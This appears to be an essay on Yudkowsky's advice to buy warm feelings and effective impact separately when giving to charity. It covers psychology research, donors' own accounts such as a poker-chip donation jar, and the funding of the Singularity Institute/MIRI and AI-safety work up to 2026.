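Longer tasks do reduce self-control. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (2025), Dang, Xiao and colleagues had people spend 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding task that required them to keep overriding the urge to look at something. Across 14 samples with 2,078 people, those who did the task had less self-control afterward (*d* = 0.31 to 0.35). Defenders of the theory also favor longer tasks, and *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024) calls the effect well established.

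The psychologist Michael Inzlicht accepts the new result but thinks it shows ordinary tiredness. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he argues that tired people become less willing to make an effort, and that this does not require a special store of self-control. The new result also does not vindicate the hundreds of older studies that relied on a few minutes of effort. His explanation seems simpler, and under either explanation there is little reason to think that people need to restore their willpower after every small temptation.

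All these experiments are about losing willpower, whereas Yudkowsky was talking about getting it back. Kurt Gray, then a doctoral student at Harvard, came closer to testing this. According to *Doing good (or evil) increases physical strength* (Bownds, 2010), people in his experiments held up a five-pound weight for longer after donating to charity. They also lasted longer with a hand grip. But people also held the weight for longer when they imagined harming someone and wrote about it.

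Gray suggested that people expect both heroes and villains to be tough, and become tougher when they see themselves as either, according to Harvard Gazette's *Strength in naughty or nice* (2010). This gives Yudkowsky some support, but holding up a weight is very different from going back to difficult work. Yudkowsky was also out on a walk when he found the open trunk, so he could not easily tell how much of his recovery came from the good deed rather than the break.

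### Whether visible help makes donors happier

Giving seems to make people happier, at least briefly. In a registered replication by Aknin, Dunn and colleagues (2020), *Does Spending Money on Others Promote Happiness?*, 712 students bought something either for themselves or for a stranger in need, and those who bought for the stranger were happier right afterward. In a second experiment, 1,950 adults only recalled past spending, and those who remembered spending on someone else were no happier than those who remembered spending on themselves. A more engaging version of the recall task, with 5,199 people, found a small difference in favor of spending on others.

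There is less evidence on whether donors get more joy from seeing the result, as Yudkowsky expected. In *Making a Difference Matters* (2013), Aknin and colleagues asked people to donate either to UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, or to Spread the Net, which explained that donations bought bed nets against malaria. People who gave more were happier only if they gave to Spread the Net. The experiment was much smaller than the 2020 replication, but it suggests that a clear description of what a gift does can produce fuzzies without a meeting. This complicates Yudkowsky's strict separation, because malaria nets are also a standard example of a highly effective purchase.

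Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, ran five studies with 7,996 people. Adding a picture or a story about one child made people feel more, but did not make them willing to give more. A letter from the parents of a child with cancer reduced the amount people said they would give. The studies measured sympathy and sadness at reading an appeal, rather than joy at having helped. Even so, the results fit Yudkowsky's view that strong feelings are a poor guide to how much to give.

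Moche and colleagues also tested a simple way to make people pay more attention to numbers. They asked some participants how much they would give to buy a Christmas present for one poor child, and then how much they would give for 20 children. These participants offered an average of $90 for the 20, compared with $47 from people who had not thought about one child first. The gifts were also hypothetical, but the result suggests that donors can start from their feeling for one person and multiply.

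### Whether a good deed licenses doing less

Feeling that they have done their good deed for the day might also lead people to do less good afterward, which psychologists call moral licensing. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) combined 91 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* and found an average effect of *d* = 0.31.

That average is probably too high, since journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Kuper and Bott (2019) tried to correct for this in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* One method reduced the effect to 0.18, and another to about zero. Rotella and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, found that licensing was stronger when other people were watching. If that is right, five years of bragging about the X-Prize would carry a greater risk of licensing for the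 billionaire than an anonymous check to a student.

Even a small licensing effect could matter, because the main donation is much larger than the fuzzies budget. In the earlier model, if $50 of personal deeds led the donor to cut the $950 donation by 10%, the cut would lose 9,500 utilons, nearly twice the number lost by spending the $50 on deeds. Making the large donation first would avoid most of this risk.

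## How rationalists and effective altruists used the advice

Some people who liked Yudkowsky's advice described their own giving on LessWrong. The earliest example is a comment on *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* by the reader who planned to send part of some wedding donations to Yudkowsky's unnamed employer. This reader volunteered for two hours a week at a local charity for children with learning difficulties and gave cash to the Gates Foundation, which seemed better qualified to calculate what a donation would achieve. This arrangement fits the advice closely, but the reader had adopted it for the same reasons before seeing the essay.

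Another reader did find the idea new. They had stopped volunteering and giving to charities like those for lost puppies because they had concluded that it was better to work and donate the pay. Now they were struggling with procrastination and planned to rethink this approach. A third reader recommended getting warm feelings from friends and family rather than from helping people in distress.

### Gifts that will probably change nothing

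Tomasik thought the advice could be useful even to people who accept that they should maximize expected value. A donor who gives 95% to high-risk causes and 5% to directly observable help does nearly as much expected good as one who gives everything to the high-risk causes, losing at most 5% if returns are constant. Because of scope insensitivity, that 5% may be enough to satisfy the donor's feelings.

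A forum member wondered who the advice was for, since utilitarians tend not to worry about fuzzies and other people would not be interested in the argument. Tomasik answered that he might well follow it himself, because he wanted to know that he had reduced at least some suffering. Many speculative projects have a more than 99.9% chance of making no difference, and he found it hard to live with such odds for all his efforts. At those odds, fewer than one in 1,000 people like him would ever make a difference, though that one might do enough good to justify the efforts of all the others.

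Work on AI risk is a clear example. If it succeeds, a catastrophe doesn't happen, and donors can't tell whether their money helped prevent it or meet anyone they saved. They therefore have the most to gain from getting their fuzzies somewhere else. The cause also appeals less to the general public. In a 2024 survey of 4,890 US adults by the research organization Rethink Priorities, respondents supported donations to cancer research and mental health more than donations to AI risk.

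Tomasik suspected that the desire for fuzzies also explains much of what donors call risk aversion. Two or three of his friends avoided highly speculative projects, and he thought people who "diversify" their giving mostly want to keep feeling good about it if one cause fails. If so, a small gift with a guaranteed result might make them more willing to take risks with the rest.

### The altruism chip jar

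The most detailed account of someone using the idea is *Optimizing Fuzzies And Utilons*, which the LessWrong member orthonormal posted on 1 January 2011. The previous summer, orthonormal had refused to give to a nice but inefficient cause and felt bad about it. Making many small donations to better causes was too much work, and card fees would take a larger share of each. Waiting until the end of the year to write one large check was efficient but not very rewarding.

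Orthonormal's solution was a set of jars labelled with the names of efficient charities, and a supply of poker chips. Whenever orthonormal felt like doing a good deed, especially after turning down a less efficient one, they put a chip of suitable value into a jar. At the end of the year, orthonormal added up the chips and gave $1,370 to the Singularity Institute and $566 to VillageReach, a health charity that GiveWell ranked first at the time.

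Orthonormal got both fuzzies and utilons from the same $1,936 rather than buying them separately. Dropping a weighted clay chip into a jar produced the feeling, months before the checks did the good. None of the money went to a fuzzy cause, so if the feeling is strong enough, the jar is cheaper than even a 5% budget for fuzzies.

The second jar broke Landsburg's rule against splitting small donations. On days when orthonormal felt less optimistic about the Singularity Institute, orthonormal could still put in a chip to save lives in poor countries. The two jars seemed to increase the total rather than divide a fixed sum. Orthonormal gave more that year than in any earlier one, but had also been a poor graduate student until the fall, so the jars may not fully explain the increase.

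To limit moral licensing, orthonormal put the chips in at the end of the day. Another reader, when asked to give to an inefficient cause at a workplace fundraiser, instead wrote a check to a favorite charity on the spot, for about as much as the whole event raised.

In late December 2011, Louie appealed for donations to the Singularity Institute in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*. orthonormal, who invented the chip jar, replied that they had just emptied it and given $1,850, or 35% more than the institute's share a year earlier. By 2013, according to *Optimizing Fuzzies And Utilons*, the labels had changed to "Maximally Effective Altruism" and "Directly Helping People Now", and orthonormal chose the charities only when it was time to donate. In a 2014 update, orthonormal added that forming the habit while poor had mattered more than the amount,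 and that they had since given more as their means grew. This is good evidence that the method lasted for orthonormal, who enjoyed poker chips, but it is only one case.

### Small donors and a few large ones

The money in the jar went to the Singularity Institute, which relied on both small gifts and very large ones. In early 2010, the institute's backers promised to match up to $100,000 in donations. With a few days left and $11,840 still to raise, Anissimov (2010) appealed to supporters on the institute's blog. About 45 donors responded with about $4,500, an average of $100 each, and the institute later reached its goal.

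Some of these gifts were large for the people who made them. One donor was giving 22.5% of their gross income that year. Another, in India, gave $500, about 3% of a year's income after tax. A third canceled a monthly donation to a group whose causes included high-speed rail and gave monthly to the institute instead.

Not everyone was willing to back a single cause. One reader said that with a lot of money to donate, they would feel like giving half to GiveWell or something similar, in case their fear of AI was irrational, though they could find no mathematical reason for this. Under Yudkowsky's scheme, they could call the hedge a purchase of fuzzies, but he thought fuzzies should cost far less than half the budget.

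Many donors seem to have enjoyed giving to the institute. One hoped that $150 would count as their good deed for the day, and the donor in India compared friendly AI (AI that reliably benefits humanity) to a story about good nobodies who become superheroes. People also announced their gifts on LessWrong, where other readers praised them and upvoted their comments. During a later fundraiser, someone joked that the institute was selling karma, the site's points for popular contributions. So a gift to reduce AI risk could bring fuzzies and status if the donor's community admired it.

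That later fundraiser ran until 20 January 2011. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, who ran a software startup, matched donations up to $125,000, and the institute raised the full amount. The Singularity Institute's *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) offered the same sum again, from more than a dozen backers.

A single donor still mattered more than any of these groups. In 2011, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell interviewed people from the institute about its finances. According to his notes, it spent around $500,000 a year and had received between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year. The investor Peter Thiel had given $250,000 of that, or between 36% and 50%.

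Yudkowsky's own salary was about $80,000, the highest listed in the notes, so he had a financial interest in readers deciding that AI risk was the best use of their money. The 2009 essay names no AI charity, but its advice to ignore ambiguity aversion favors causes with unknown odds of success. After the chip jar post received 34 upvotes, he promoted it to LessWrong's main page, and a reader warned that he might seem to favor content that helped build his own organization.

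On the other hand, he pressed donors less than his interests would have justified. In the 2010 fundraising thread, he said he usually avoided pushing people to concentrate their donations, because he assumed most people's charity was fragile. The institute was less cautious. When a student asked whether to pay off loans before donating, a supporter consulted Vassar, then the institute's president, and reported that having the money now was worth more to the institute than the interest on the loans, so anyone who could give now should.

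### Whether the institute was the best buy

In GiveWell's short blog post *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky agreed that advanced AI carries enormous risks and benefits, but he did not think the Singularity Institute was a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. Some readers replied that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than anything a charity can do for people alive today.

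Karnofsky feared that this was a case of "Pascal's Mugging". In the thought experiment, a stranger demands money and promises an enormous benefit. The story is almost certainly false, but if the promised benefit is big enough, multiplying it by its probability seems to oblige the victim to pay. Karnofsky was willing to act on small probabilities that he trusted, and said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths. He distrusted a probability that he could not estimate at all and kept above zero only because his brain could not assign a low enough number.

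Nick Beckstead, a commenter, compared donating with voting. A voter in some US swing states has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody calls voting a Pascal's mugging. Suppose a donor has the same chance of reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With about 7 billion people alive, a one-point reduction would save 70 million lives on average, so the donor would save an average of seven. Beckstead thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly achieve this, but admitted he could not show it.

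In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky raised more practical doubts. He accepted much of the institute's case about AI but saw few impressive achievements, such as patents or commercially useful inventions, to suggest that it had the right team. The institute replied that publishing knowledge about how to build general AI could be dangerous. It also said that it had no immediate plans for using more funding, apart from ideas such as better facilities and a panel of experts to interpret the literature on topics like nutrition. Both sides rejected the argument that an infinitesimal chance of success was enough.

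Louie later complained that Karnofsky had spoken to someone who ran a student program and knew little about the budget. Karnofsky answered that Vassar had arranged the meeting and that both Vassar and the chief operating officer had corrected the notes. By then the institute had published a strategic plan, which weakened the objection about its plans.

In the same discussion, Karnofsky and Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, disagreed about how far to trust large estimates. Karnofsky wanted donors to combine each estimate with a prior, their expectation before seeing the evidence. A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the prior for a charity's good per dollar is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates the charity's value at *X*, with a standard error also equal to *X*, because larger claims tend to be less certain. The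 best guess is then

*X* / (1 + *X*²).

This gives 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.001 for a claim of 1,000, so the donor should expect less as the claim gets larger.

Shulman agreed that donors need a prior but objected to the bell curves Karnofsky had used as examples. In the calculation above, a charity's chance of scoring more than 10 is about one in 10²³. Shulman said history had shown such a distribution to be badly wrong, since a few efforts, like the eradication of smallpox, did vastly more good than others. A lognormal prior has a fatter tail, but he thought even that ruled out humanity's long-term survival in advance, which he considered absurd.

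Karnofsky replied that he had not endorsed any particular distribution, and that one of them would have to be more specific before they could settle the matter. Shulman seems right about the bell curve. But a fatter tail only makes extraordinarily effective charities possible. Donors still needed evidence that the Singularity Institute was one, and Karnofsky's doubts about its team did not depend on which distribution was correct.

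Shulman also pointed out that a fat-tailed prior raises the value of ordinary charities. If vaccinating children in Africa slightly improves humanity's chances of survival, it also contributes to the same huge payoff. He wrote that vaccination might be a billion times less cost-effective than work aimed directly at extinction risks, but probably not 10²⁰ times less.

### AI-risk funding up to 2026

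The institute, renamed MIRI, kept its small donors but became much larger. Its then executive director reported that 263 donors had given $631,957 in a summer fundraiser, an average of about $2,400 each (Soares, 2015). Helped by generous gifts in 2020 and 2021, MIRI went six years without a fundraiser. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, roughly 14 times the 2011 figure, and its median projection for 2026 was $8 million (MIRI, 2025).

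MIRI held another fundraiser in December 2025, with a target of $6 million. According to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), donors gave $1.8 million and matching added $1.6 million, making it MIRI's largest fundraiser. Then Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Those two gifts totaled nearly four times what the fundraiser brought in. MIRI has had thousands of donors since 2000, according to its *Transparency and Financials*, but the few who have given at least $500,000 include Tallinn, the Thiel Foundation and several cryptocurrency investors.

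The $1,850 from the chip jar would have covered about 0.4% of the institute's annual spending in 2011 and would cover about 0.02% of its 2026 budget. Donors still find it hard to judge what their money achieves. During the 2025 fundraiser, a reader asked for a list of projects and their costs. A MIRI employee replied that the institute had kept research private for fear of speeding up AI, but that this was not the reason it didn't publish an exhaustive list of outputs and budgets.

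MIRI is now a small part of a field that depends on very large funders. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, was funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. The next wave of funding, which Stan put at $40 billion a year, depended on two AI companies going public.

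In late November, Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* what would happen if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years. Chen suspected that Tallinn, Moskovitz and donors who worked at AI companies were heavily exposed to AI. One person he consulted quoted an estimate from Anthropic's model Claude that a crash had a 10% chance of happening, but would have guessed higher. Small donations might do more good after a crash, since large funders would have less to give, though another comment suggested that safety funding might then be worth much less.

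### A classic on the EA Forum

Yudkowsky's distinction also spread to people with no particular interest in AI. A LessWrong wiki entry started by PeerInfinity repeated the advice to pursue fuzzies separately. Scott Alexander's *Efficient Charity: Do Unto Others...*, posted in December 2010, linked to the essay and received 210 points on LessWrong. Alexander's piece reappeared on the EA Forum in 2013.

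Later, someone shared Yudkowsky's essay in the main effective altruism group on Facebook, where it drew a lot of attention from people who had not come to the movement through LessWrong. Aaron Gertler then reposted it on the EA Forum and called it a classic. By 2023 the forum had Portuguese and Japanese translations of the essay.

One EA Forum reader disliked the tone and thought the essay would discourage an average person with money from donating at all. The reader cited Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, who found in 2007 that thinking analytically about charity can reduce giving. The reader wanted the movement to first appeal to people's warm feelings, perhaps with a celebrity ambassador such as Taylor Swift, and then direct their money toward effective causes.

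A fundraiser replied that Yudkowsky was writing for people already committed to effective giving, but had a different complaint, that the essay treats gifts to synagogues, soup kitchens and schools as little more than a way to keep people interested in more important causes. The fundraiser thought this undervalues what local groups do and may make people who identify with them defensive rather than change how they give. The fundraiser preferred to ask a donor who cared about schools in New York to split their money with a program that achieved the same thing for ten times as many people. Giving Multiplier makes a similar offer to donors.

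Yudkowsky says that deeds done for fuzzies must really help, so he does not treat local charity as worthless. Still, the complaint about defensiveness is plausible, and he gives donors no reason to value a soup kitchen beyond the meals it serves and the feeling it provides.

Another forum writer thought the distinction fails when people apply it to their work. Someone may need to find a job interesting to do it well for years, so the fuzzies are "load-bearing" and produce utilons themselves. Yudkowsky could accept this, since he thinks good deeds keep him altruistic. But it is hard to get the two separately when both come from the same job.

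### What links and surveys can show

People kept reading the essay and linking to it in later posts. The most popular of these, from February 2024, is *Can we help individual people cost-effectively? Our trial with three sick kids*, which received 420 points on the EA Forum. Its title raises the possibility that donors can help an identifiable person and still get good value. Another post, from April 2026, has a title modeled on the essay's, *Purchase Optics and Results Separately*.

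Votes are a poor measure of the essay's influence, however, because readers were voting on the posts that linked to it. The second post on the list, with 336 points, is a critique of interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside AI models. A writer can also link to an essay just to explain a word. The donors' own accounts are better evidence of what people did, but those who tried the advice and gave up had less reason to write about it.

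In an early survey of effective altruists, LessWrong was one of the three most common places where people had first heard of the movement, so many respondents could easily have come across the essay. *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014* examines a critic's observation that self-described effective altruists on LessWrong had a median donation of $0. After controlling for age and income, it finds that they gave more than other members, which suggests that many were simply young or poor.

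Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* found that the median respondent had given 3.23% of their income in 2018, and that 20% had given at least 10%. Global poverty received more money than any other cause. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* found that the priority respondents give to AI risk has risen steadily since the survey first included it, but people do not always donate to the cause they rank highest.

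Rethink Priorities' *Donations*, based on the 2020 survey, reports a median gift of $528 for 2019. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the median respondent could spend about $26 on fuzzies. Just 1.3% of donors gave 60% of the total, so whether the advice increased the total depends largely on how it affected those donors' giving. The survey figures do not show whether it did, since they do not separate donors who followed the advice from those who had never heard of it.
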